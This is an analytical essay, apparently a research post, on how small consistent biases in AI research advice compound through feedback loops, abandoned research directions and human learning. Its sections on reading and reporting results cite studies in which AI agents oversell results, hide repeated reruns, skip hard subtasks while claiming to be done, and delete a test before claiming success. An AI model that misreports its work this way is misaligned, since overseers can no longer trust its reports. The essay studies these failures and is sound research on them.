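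The AI's disagreement with the community matters more because reviewers also rated its ideas lower. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals, without being told which were which. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals that resembled a 2026 paper and 26 points for those that resembled none. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the proposals resembling no paper are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

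That is probably right on average, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The reviewers guessed that an AI wrote 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers, so many of them may have marked a proposal down because they suspected its source. Published papers are also a selected group, because ideas that fail usually go unpublished. Even if the quality gap is real, it is not a *d*, because a team can use it to predict worse ideas but not which approach will get too many hours.

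### Predictions with a result to check against

Experiments provide a reference point that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result, and stated the probability that the result would pass it. A separate model then ran the experiments, and 412 of the 415 produced a result.

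GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. This split may reflect differences in pass rates rather than in optimism. The four models that overestimated had the lowest pass rates, between 20% and 38%, and the two that underestimated had the highest, 48% and 55%. Answering "about 43%" every time would have produced the same pattern of overestimates and underestimates. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also set stricter tests than the others, usually requiring one end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, and may not have fully allowed for how hard such tests are to pass.

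Kanke reports the direction of these errors but not their average size, though the forecasts' Brier scores indicate how large an average error would matter. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.120, so its typical gap was about 0.35, the square root of that score. An average overestimate of only 3.5 percentage points, a tenth of that gap, would give a *d* of 0.1. Kanke has published the forecasts and outcomes, so anyone can calculate the actual values. But with about 70 forecasts per model, the standard error of *d* would be at least 0.12, too large to distinguish 0.1 from zero.

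A *d* for forecasts also wouldn't translate directly into drift. If an AI overrates every experiment by the same amount, its ranking of them doesn't change, and the team in the running example would still divide its time correctly between activations and behavior. The team would drift only if the AI overrated one side more than the other. Kanke's experiments aren't divided into sides like this, although someone could classify them and compare how much the AI overrates each group.

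The models' rankings had a more uniform lean. Kanke asked each model to rank its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. The models ranked the experiment they had written first at the top 47% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Of the experiments written first, 61% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of those written fifth. Top-ranked experiments passed their thresholds 47% of the time, and bottom-ranked ones 29%. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of a correctness argument in the paper's appendix.

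This suggests a shared preference for familiar experiments that are likely to succeed. It is unclear whether this is a bias, because no human researchers did the same task. Obvious experiments are often worth running first, and the three AI auditors that judged the results also tended to prefer experiments that had passed, mostly because those gave clearer evidence. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favorite 38% of the time. That is better than chance, but not detectably better than always picking the experiment the model wrote first.

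An earlier study found much less bias. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, along with the results that showed which idea worked better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search older literature. The model picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On 45 harder pairs it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five human experts scored 48.9%.

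The system was also tested for leans that human experts might have. It was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it did not favor novelty. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas did little to mislead it. It slightly favored ideas with longer descriptions. When the more mathematically complex idea had lost, the complexity often misled the human experts but not the system.

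Comparisons like these can be converted into a *d*. Suppose the longer idea is the correct choice in half the pairs, and the system is right in 82% of those pairs but only 72% of the others. The system then picks the longer idea in 55% of all pairs instead of 50%, which makes *d* about 0.1. If the accuracy gap were five points instead of ten, *d* would be about 0.05. So an accuracy gap that looks harmless in a robustness test can still matter after a few hundred answers.

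The result also applies to an unusual system, which Wen and colleagues had trained on the outcomes of thousands of experiments. Such training discourages reliance on anything that doesn't predict success. Without it, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did about as well as guessing. GPT-4.1 favored older ideas when it could read only the abstracts of related papers, and summaries of the full papers reduced that bias. The study is good evidence that developers can remove a lean when they have outcomes to train on, but weaker evidence that an ordinary chatbot has no lean when asked about research with no known outcome.

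### Reading and reporting results

A research program also drifts if its AI misreads results in a consistent direction, and several researchers report that AIs make their own work look better than it is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method as good as one that humans had published in a recent paper, which the models had not seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the evaluators excluded improvements from outside the task and accounted for slower training.

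The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also overstated the novelty of their methods. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate and how much was confusion.

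Reporting the best of several runs turns noise into bias. If run-to-run noise follows a bell curve and the runs are equally good, the best of two will average 0.56 standard deviations above their true mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. Reporting the best of five therefore adds more than ten times the bias of the running example, measured in standard deviations of a single run. Any of these scores could also have come from a single run reported honestly.

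Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) gives a broader account of overselling, based only on his own experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. It tended to skip the harder parts, where a failure would have been obvious. If he asked directly whether it had done everything, it usually admitted right away that it had not.

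Greenblatt suspects that training rewards work that appears successful, especially where success is hard to check. He doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging anything. He warns that his use is unusual, because he gives AIs very hard tasks and lets them run for a long time without supervision. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year for work like his. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree, which would include many questions in alignment research.

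Severe misrepresentation is uncommon in ordinary coding. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organization Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the whole set. If 2% of the answers in the running example were wrong by 50 hours in the same direction and the rest were unbiased, the average error would again be one hour. But a 50-hour error is well outside the 20-hour band of competent disagreement, so a careful reviewer might catch it. Mild exaggeration is harder to catch, and Zhang's figure doesn't measure how often it happens.

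In another study, agents were too quick to report failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale.

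Both agents started with ambitious hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, then abandoned them on thin evidence. One dropped its main positive claim after an early test found no effect. The other was supposed to design a detector that would warn when the character of a model's input data had changed. It ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and, with about 110 hours left, wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the human authors called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The tests behind these negative findings mostly used small, artificial or hand-picked data.

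Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a more attractive conclusion. This surprised them, as 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to manipulate or select results. When the agents reviewed their own drafts, they never recommended acceptance, but they mostly gave a "weak reject" where the human experts gave a clear rejection. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The core team also disclosed that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

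GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its results in Epoch AI's test, but in a repeat of one of Kirgis and colleagues' projects, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. Epoch AI had asked for a method that would beat a strong baseline, so a negative result meant failure. Kirgis and colleagues had asked for a publishable paper, which could still be based on a negative result. Their agents could not decline to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to settle for a negative result.

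The direction of a lean can therefore depend on the assignment as well as the model. The two studies found opposite leans on whether the method works, but both found a lean toward finished work, because the inflated score and the hasty negative result each let the agent present a completed piece of work. Greenblatt's explanation fits both. If it is right, an AI that has to make the probe work may exaggerate its success, while one that has to write up whether probes work may give up on them after one bad dataset. A team that always words its questions the same way could get a consistent lean in either direction.

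### How much of the error is random

The strongest evidence against a consistent lean comes from *The Hot Mess of AI*, which separates bias from variance. The study tested models from mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. It calculated what share of the average squared error (squared bias plus variance) came from variance. That share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions, and the errors on long, difficult tasks were mostly inconsistent.

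Research questions are often long and difficult, so this is some reason to expect more noise and less bias. But a small bias can survive in errors that are almost entirely random. If the bias on a task is *d* times the noise, the variance share is 1/(1 + *d*²). A *d* of 0.5 gives a share of 80%, and a *d* of 0.1 gives 99%. By this measure, the errors of the AI in the running example would look almost entirely random, but they would still move the team by 400 hours in a year. The share also rises if noise grows while the bias stays the same. Doubling the noise in the example to 20 hours would lower *d* to 0.05 without changing the expected drift over the year.

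Greater capability might reduce bias. In a controlled experiment with small networks trained to imitate the steps of an optimization procedure, bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. If research advice followed the same pattern, stronger models would lean less. The results for real language models were mixed. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were either as consistent as those of smaller models or less so.

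All of these measurements needed a definite target, such as the right answer to a multiple-choice question or a program that passes its tests. The researchers say this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals. A choice between two research directions has no definite target. They also found that combining several answers to the same question reduces the variance, as theory predicts. If a team averaged five replies to every question, the noise would shrink but the replies' common lean would remain, so *d* would go up.

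## How a biased answer affects the answers that follow

A team that asks what to do with a free week usually gives the AI its notes, recent results and existing code, so earlier answers can influence later ones. The additive model ignores this feedback, which can matter more than the size of the original bias. If earlier answers have filled the notes with behavioral tests, the AI may suggest even more of them, because one more test takes little work to write and looks like the natural next step. It may instead suggest fewer if the notes make it obvious that activations have had too little attention.

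### Three kinds of feedback

Let *x*(*t*) be the drift after *t* answers, measured, like *d*, in units of the noise. Adding feedback to the additive model gives:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *x*(*t*) + *d* + noise

The number *a* is the fraction of the existing drift that carries over to the next step. If nothing amplifies the drift, *a* is 1 − *k*, where *k* is the correction rate. If existing drift causes more drift, *a* can exceed 1. Leaving out the noise, a program that starts with no drift can develop in three ways:

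- **If *a* is below 1,** drift levels off at *d*/(1 − *a*), where each step removes as much drift as the next answer adds. For *a* = 0.9 the limit is 10*d*, and the program gets nine-tenths of the way there in 22 answers.
- **If *a* is exactly 1,** drift grows in a straight line, to *t* × *d*. This is the additive model.
- **If *a* is above 1,** drift grows exponentially, to *d* × (*a*^*t* − 1)/(*a* − 1). For *a* = 1.05 it reaches about 209*d* after 50 answers, compared with 50*d* without feedback.

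In the running example, *d* corresponds to one hour per answer and the noise to ten hours. The last column of the table includes the noise.

| Carry-over (*a*) | Drift from bias after 50 answers (hours) | Drift from bias after 400 answers (hours) | Chance that the program has drifted toward behavioral tests after 400 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 39 | 98 | 92% |
| 1 | 50 | 400 | 98% |
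| 1.01 | 64 | about 5,250 | 92% |
| 1.05 | 209 | beyond any real limit | 74% |

The number of misplaced hours cannot keep growing exponentially, because a team has limited hours. If five people work 10,000 hours a year and should split them evenly, they can misplace at most 5,000. When *a* is 1.05, the formula exceeds that limit after about 114 answers, and by then the team would have stopped work on activations.

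The three middle rows are hard to tell apart early on because they differ by at most 25 hours after 50 answers, while noise typically moves the program by 55 to 90 hours. After 400 answers, the largest of the three is more than 50 times the smallest. A team could therefore work for months in a program with runaway feedback without seeing anything unusual.

Feedback also acts on the noise, which is why the last column peaks at *a* = 1. When *a* is 0.9, random errors typically keep the program about 23 hours from where it should be, compared with 10 hours from bias, and running the program longer doesn't change this. When *d* is 0.1, bias outgrows noise only if *a* is above about 0.98. When *a* is 1.05, an error in the first few answers grows as fast as the bias does. In about a quarter of such programs, the early errors outweigh the bias, and the team ends up far toward activations even though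 its AI favors behavioral tests.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert from recorded examples. For example, a program might learn to steer a car from recordings of a good driver, who is rarely near the edge of the road. The recordings therefore contain few examples of how to get back from there. A small steering error can put the program in a situation it never trained for, where it is more likely to make another error.

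Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the learner errs with probability *ε* per step in situations the expert would reach. Over *T* steps, it has *T* chances to make a first mistake, which can affect up to *T* steps. If the loss at each step is at most one unit, the extra loss is therefore at most *T*²*ε*. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the bound would be only *Tε*.

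Error growth with the square of the sequence length is a worst case, but it does occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from Kääriäinen (2006) in which a system predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In effect, a mistake reverses every later output until another mistake reverses them back. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the paper's formula gives about 62 wrong outputs in a sequence of 400, compared with 0.4 if the errors were independent.

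The feedback equation also produces a square when *a* is 1. Drift then grows linearly, and if the harm at each step equals the drift at that step, the total harm after *T* steps is about *d* × *T*²/2. If the program corrects some of its drift at each step, so that *a* is 0.9, drift soon levels off and the total harm then grows linearly.

Ross and colleagues later proposed DAgger, a method whose extra loss, under some conditions, grows only linearly with the number of steps, *T*. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the examples so far. If the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches is *ε*, and one wrong action adds at most *u* to the loss when the expert takes over afterward, the total extra loss is at most *u* × *T* × *ε*. This bound is linear as long as *u* does not grow with *T*, which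 is true if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If a mistake ruins everything after it, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound then grows with the square of *T*.

For a research team, the equivalent would be a human expert who answers the questions the AI-guided program has reached, rather than a fixed set of typical questions. Some mistakes would also have to be easy to undo. A team can usually resume work on a probe after neglecting it for a month, but may not be able to if the only person who understood it has left.

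Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a learner's error can sometimes grow only linearly with the number of steps, even if it never consults the expert again. The learner must use one set of parameters for all steps and train on the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving a low probability to what the expert did. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation. If the expert's choices are partly random, error can again grow with the square of the number of steps unless mistakes are recoverable. The main results also assume that the learner could in principle copy the expert exactly, so that more examples bring its errors toward zero, which does not hold for an AI with a lasting bias.

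Error can also grow much faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies learners that choose actions from a continuous range, as a robot does when it sets a motor's force. It proves that for some problems the error of a simple, smooth learner grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles down when left alone. In such a system, a learner that misjudges how its surroundings respond can amplify small errors by trying to copy the expert. In one simulation, doing nothing produced larger errors than any of the trained controllers at first, but smaller errors later. More complex controllers reduced the problem, as did committing to several actions at a time.

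These theorems describe the worst case, and none of them shows that a research program behaves that way. They do identify two things to check in a program: whether its AI performs as well on the questions it has led the team to as on the questions people used to test it, and whether the team can recover after going in a wrong direction.

### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's earlier errors cause later ones in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best model tested without written reasoning had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

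Sinha and colleagues tested how a model's earlier errors affect its later answers by replacing its earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, which they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, but models that reason before they answer were not affected.

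This is good evidence that errors can carry over, but it has limited bearing on today's leading models, which do reason before answering. The task also has a correct answer at every step, so a model can ignore a history that looks wrong and redo the sum. It can't correct a year of slightly lopsided research choices in its notes that way. The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that models can keep a simple counter over lengths at which they fail to keep the running total, because each step of the total also requires a lookup and a two-digit addition.

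The planted errors had no particular direction, so they show how mistakes multiply but not how a bias grows. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) examines a bias that does have a direction. GPT-4, Gemini and other models of that time repeatedly criticized and revised their own answers, and over ten rounds they overrated those answers more and more. This happened mainly because the scores they gave kept rising while the answers did not improve. A team that has one AI revise the same research plan ten times may run into the same problem.

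### Texts passed down a chain

The telephone game can be used to estimate *a* from data. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a human-written text, passed its output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued this way for 50 calls. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran every combination five times and scored each text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

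For each model, instruction and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 calls from the value at the start:

final value = intercept + slope × initial value

If the final text went through another 50 calls, the same line should apply again. Each repetition brings the value closer to the point where input and output are equal, which is intercept/(1 − slope). Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor and define its strength as 1 − slope, because every 50 calls multiply the distance to it by the slope. A strength of 0 means that differences between the starting texts survive in full, and a strength of 1 means the starting text has no influence on the result.

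Suppose the fitted line for positivity has an intercept of 0.4 and a slope of 0.2. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58. The attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. In the feedback equation, the slope is *a* raised to the 50th power, so *a* is about 0.97 per call, and the attractor is at *d*/(1 − *a*).

Every combination they tested had a slope that implies an attractor, so nothing in the experiment grew without limit. But an *a* below 1 is reassuring only if the pull is toward the right answer, and in these chains it was toward whatever the model tends to write. Suppose an even split of effort would be best for the team in the running example, but its AI's answers favor spending 80% on behavior, and each answer closes 1% of the gap between the current split and that figure. No answer moves the split by more than 0.3 percentage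 points, yet after 400 answers the team spends more than 79% of its effort on behavior. Here *a* is 0.99, and the drift levels off at 80%.

Open-ended instructions produced the strongest attractors. The pull was strongest for "continue," weaker for "take inspiration," and weakest for "rephrase." Perez and colleagues confirmed this in a further experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed. When a model rephrases a text, it has to keep the meaning, so its own habits have less influence than when it continues a text and has to supply the content itself. In a research program, summarizing a probe's results is a bit like rephrasing, while suggesting what to try next is more like continuing. If the comparison holds, suggestions should drift toward the AI's preferences faster than summaries do.

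The output of a single call was a poor predictor of a chain's final output. When the instruction was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one call, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic after nine. Some properties also changed in different directions depending on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Toxicity, by contrast, quickly fell to near zero.

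Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found that facts erode in much the same way. They had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a news item about a lorry driver fined for dropping slabs that wrecked a passing car became one about a small car that received compensation for a collision with a rock. For one model, factual accuracy on news articles fell about four times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter prompts and less random sampling slowed the decline. Alternating between two models did not reliably help, and with French it did worse than using either model alone.

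In both experiments, each model call after the first received only the previous call's output, whereas a research team regularly gets new experimental results that no model wrote. The chains are therefore better evidence about long stretches of planning and summarizing between experiments than about a whole research program.

### Chains of learners

Theory about how languages evolve explains why the starting point of such a chain eventually stops mattering. In iterated learning, each learner sees examples produced by the previous learner, infers a rule from them and produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assumed that learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner combines the evidence with a prior, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and then picks a hypothesis at random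 in proportion to the updated probabilities. They proved that as the chain grows longer, the chance that a learner picks a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the starting examples were. This happens because the prior influences every step, while only the first learner sees the starting examples.

Their example with two languages has the same form as the feedback equation. Suppose a learner who hears language B ends up speaking A 3% of the time, and one who hears A ends up speaking B 2% of the time. The probability that the next learner speaks A is then 0.95 times the current learner's probability, plus 0.03. It settles at 0.03/(1 − 0.95), or 60%, and gets halfway there in about 14 generations. Each learner passes on the language it heard at least 97% of the time, yet in the long run the original language makes no difference. The same would happen with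 two interpretations of a set of results if each learner were an AI working from its predecessor's summary.

In that version, the chain reproduces the learners' bias without strengthening it, so a 60% prior produces a 60% outcome. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome is more complicated if each learner instead picks the most probable hypothesis, and *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* explains that a chain of such learners may amplify an initially weak bias. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a feature shared by nearly all languages may come from a weak preference. An AI asked for its single best recommendation probably behaves more like these learners, so a mild preference could turn into a nearly uniform choice. Switching between AIs may not average out their preferences, because chains that mix learners tend to express the stronger biases.

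Evidence from outside the chain changes where the chain ends up. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, showed that if learners' ideas about a language depend partly on which things they encounter, the final language depends on the world as well as on the prior. They tested this with chains of 20 people who learned and passed on made-up words for 36 squares. The final words divided the squares mainly by size when the squares fell into two distinct size groups, and by shade when they fell into two shade groups. Each condition had only two chains, but the result supports the view that a research program that keeps taking in new results need not end up at its AI's prior.

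Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, applied the theory to AI models that train on other models' writing. They started with either ordinary text or artificially regular text, had a model write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 for ordinary text and from 0.52 to 0.33 for regular text. By the end, the starting text had almost no effect on the score, as the theory predicts.

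Discarding a random 30% of the passages in each generation did not help. Guo and colleagues also had a larger model score the passages on tasks such as whether a reader could recover the facts. When they kept the best 70%, the final score was 0.48. Selecting passages against a standard outside the chain preserved the structure. This is only partly encouraging for alignment research, because nobody has a reliable standard for its hardest questions.

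With ordinary text and no filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell. A linear feedback equation with constant *a* and *d* cannot describe this path, because without noise it drifts in only one direction when *a* is positive. A team that checked only the first three generations would have seen steady improvement. But the models had only seven billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues describe the link to Bayesian learners as a structural similarity that they have not proved.

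### People who learn an AI's lean

People are also part of a research program's feedback, because they decide what to ask and which answers to accept. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments, with 1,401 participants, on how biases pass between people and AI. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

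Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments. It classified 65.33% of new sets as "more sad." To see why the bias had grown, they trained the network on other labels. With correct labels, it was 96% accurate and nearly unbiased. When they changed 3% of the correct labels to "more sad," its bias was also 3 percentage points. But when the labels were random except for the same 3-point bias, it classified every set as "more sad." If the faces don't help predict the label, the best guess is always the more common label. Human judgments on hard research questions are also noisy, so an AI that learns from them could exaggerate a small bias in the same way.

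A new group of 50 people then did the task with the biased network. On their own, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. Over 300 trials with the network, the figure averaged 56.3%, rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. People gave these answers before they saw the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias rather than simply copying its answers.

The conversion used earlier for choices between two options gives a *d* of about 0.06 for the original participants' bias and about 0.23 for the second group's bias in its last block. In the additive model, the accumulated effect of the smaller bias exceeds the noise after about 260 answers, and that of the larger bias after 18.

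People did not amplify the bias when they worked with other people. A group that saw human judgments instead of the network's called 51.5% of the sets sad, not detectably more than before. People changed their answers 11% of the time when another person's answer differed from theirs, compared with 33% when the network's did. The difference came partly from the network's stronger bias and partly from its label. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network as a human participant, people still picked up its bias, but less of it.

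In one experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an AI algorithm that was always correct. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates. It influenced people about as much as the accurate one, but they believed it had influenced them less.

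Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once in their main experiment. The bias grew from about 3 percentage points in the original group to 11 in the last block of the second group, but they did not train another network on the second group's answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. They also did not test how long the effect lasts.

### From simple tasks to a research program

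The face experiment is a reason to expect that researchers who work with a biased AI will gradually come to share its bias, even on questions they answer alone. If so, a team's own judgment becomes a worse reference point the longer the team uses the AI. The effect would probably differ in size for researchers. Participants judged faces they had seen for half a second and had no stake in the subject, while researchers have expertise, time to think, colleagues who disagree with them, and a stake in whether the probe works. But researchers also use the same AI for months instead of 300 trials, often on questions with no clear right answer.

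None of these studies measured *a* in a real research program. Kirgis and colleagues came closest when they observed agents basing the rest of their work on a hasty reading of early failures. But two papers are not enough to estimate *a*, and there were no unbiased agents for comparison.

A team could estimate part of *a* using the method of Sinha and colleagues. It would ask its AI the same question with two versions of the project's notes, identical except that one shows 1,000 more hours of past work on behavioral tests. If *a* is 1.01, the recommendations should differ by about 10 hours on average. That is as large as the noise in a single answer, so 30 answers to each version would probably reveal the difference. Some of the difference could be good advice, because existing code makes another behavioral test less work. To separate good advice from bias, the team would also need to know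 how an unbiased adviser responds to both versions.

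## How bias decides which research directions get tested

AI advice on next steps affects which evidence a research team collects, and a small bias in that advice can eliminate an approach altogether. Teams learn how good an approach is mainly by working on it, so a team that stops training probes also stops collecting the results that could show probes were worth training. In the feedback equation, a later answer may offset earlier drift, but an abandoned line of research rarely gets corrected this way.

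### Two equally good approaches

Suppose that probes and behavioral tests are equally good at catching deception. Whenever a slot opens on the computing cluster, the team asks its AI which approach should get it. As before, the AI picks behavioral tests 55% of the time. Each slot produces one result, and results from the two approaches are equally useful on average. If the team kept both approaches going, after 400 slots it would have about 220 results from behavioral tests and 180 from probes, and the bias would do little harm.

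But few teams can keep everything going. Suppose this one drops an approach as soon as it falls ten results behind:

| Slots used | Both still running | Activations dropped | Behavioral tests dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 50 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 100 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| 200 | 4% | 84% | 11% |
| 400 | under 1% | 88% | 12% |

On average, the team drops one of the two approaches after 76 slots, when the count might be 43 to 33. The other approach then gets every slot, so a five-point lean has become a total one.

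Even if the AI had no bias, the rule would lead the team to lose a good approach. This would take 100 slots on average, and the team would be equally likely to lose either of the two approaches. The bias mostly determines which one it loses.

Waiting longer before dropping a direction makes this worse. If the team acts on a gap of five results, it takes 23 slots on average, and activations lose 73% of the time. If it waits for a gap of 20, it takes 193 slots on average, and activations lose 98% of the time. Good and bad luck have more time to cancel out during a longer wait, so the outcome depends more on the bias.

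Bias can also make the team more likely to drop the better approach. Suppose activations merited 52% of the slots. An unbiased AI would give them 52%, and the team would still drop them 31% of the time by chance. With a five-point bias against activations, the AI would give them 47%, and the team would drop them 77% of the time.

Counting results is a crude way to compare approaches, because an approach with more slots produces more results. A more careful team would compare the average quality of the results, so that having fewer slots would not count directly against probes. But averages can also mislead if the team does less work on approaches with disappointing early results.

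### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this problem the hot stove effect. Someone who burns a hand on a stove may avoid all stoves afterward and never learn that most of them are cold. People and organizations repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so they discover their mistake when they overrate an option and try it again, but not when they underrate one and stay away. This creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones.

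Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that doing less work on an option is enough for this to happen, even if the team never abandons it completely. In his example, an option has a true value of zero, and single results have a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples the option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time.

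This happens because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two results average +1, ten more results bring the expected average down to 1/6. If they average −1, one more result brings it up only to −2/3. The learner therefore gets a biased answer even though it weighs every result equally.

The same thing could happen to a team that runs two pilot studies of probes and uses the results to decide how many follow-up studies to run. The team would underrate probes by 0.14 standard deviations even if the AI had no bias, which is more than the *d* of 0.1 in the running example. If the AI also read each probe result 0.1 standard deviations too pessimistically, the total error would be 0.24, and the average number of follow-up studies would fall from 5.5 to 5.0. One round does little damage, but the team starts the next round with a lower opinion of probes and less evidence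 about them.

In Denrell's formula, the error is proportional to the spread of the results. If probes work very well on some datasets and fail on others, while behavioral tests give steady results, the effect will hurt probes more, even when the two methods are equally good on average.

Better statistics help only partly. Learners who follow Bayes' rule give small samples less weight, and Denrell shows that their beliefs are right on average. But if payoffs and prior beliefs follow bell curves, most of these learners still end up with estimates below the average they started from, balanced by a minority with higher estimates. The bias in simple averages disappears as samples accumulate, so the effect matters most for directions a team has barely tried.

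The asymmetry also affects which AI errors last. Owen and Bye found agents that exaggerated their success, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up on good hypotheses after weak early tests. Exaggerated success attracts further work, which will probably expose the error, but giving up early discourages the work that would show the hypothesis was good. In a program that follows its AI's advice, undue pessimism about a direction is therefore likely to last longer than undue optimism.

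Denrell and March found that learners who adapt more slowly or less precisely are more willing to try risky and new things, but they also stay longer with options that really are poor.

### Small biases over many promotions

Psychologists have used computer models to test whether a small bias, repeated over many rounds of selection, could explain why so few women reach the top of large companies. In the best-known model, from *Male-Female Differences* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996), employees compete for promotion through eight levels, and their performance ratings slightly favor men. *Why so Few, Still?* (Fox Tree and Vaid, 2022) reports that a 1% bias left men with 65% of the highest positions by the time the company had replaced all its original employees.

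Fox Tree and Vaid describe the bias as a 1% downgrade of women's evaluations. But Du, Nordell and Joseph, who built on the model in *Insidious Nonetheless* (2021), explain that the percentage is the share of the variance in ratings that gender accounts for. By their conversion formula, 1% of the variance corresponds to a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between men's and women's average ratings, which is twice the *d* in the running example and much larger than "1%" suggests.

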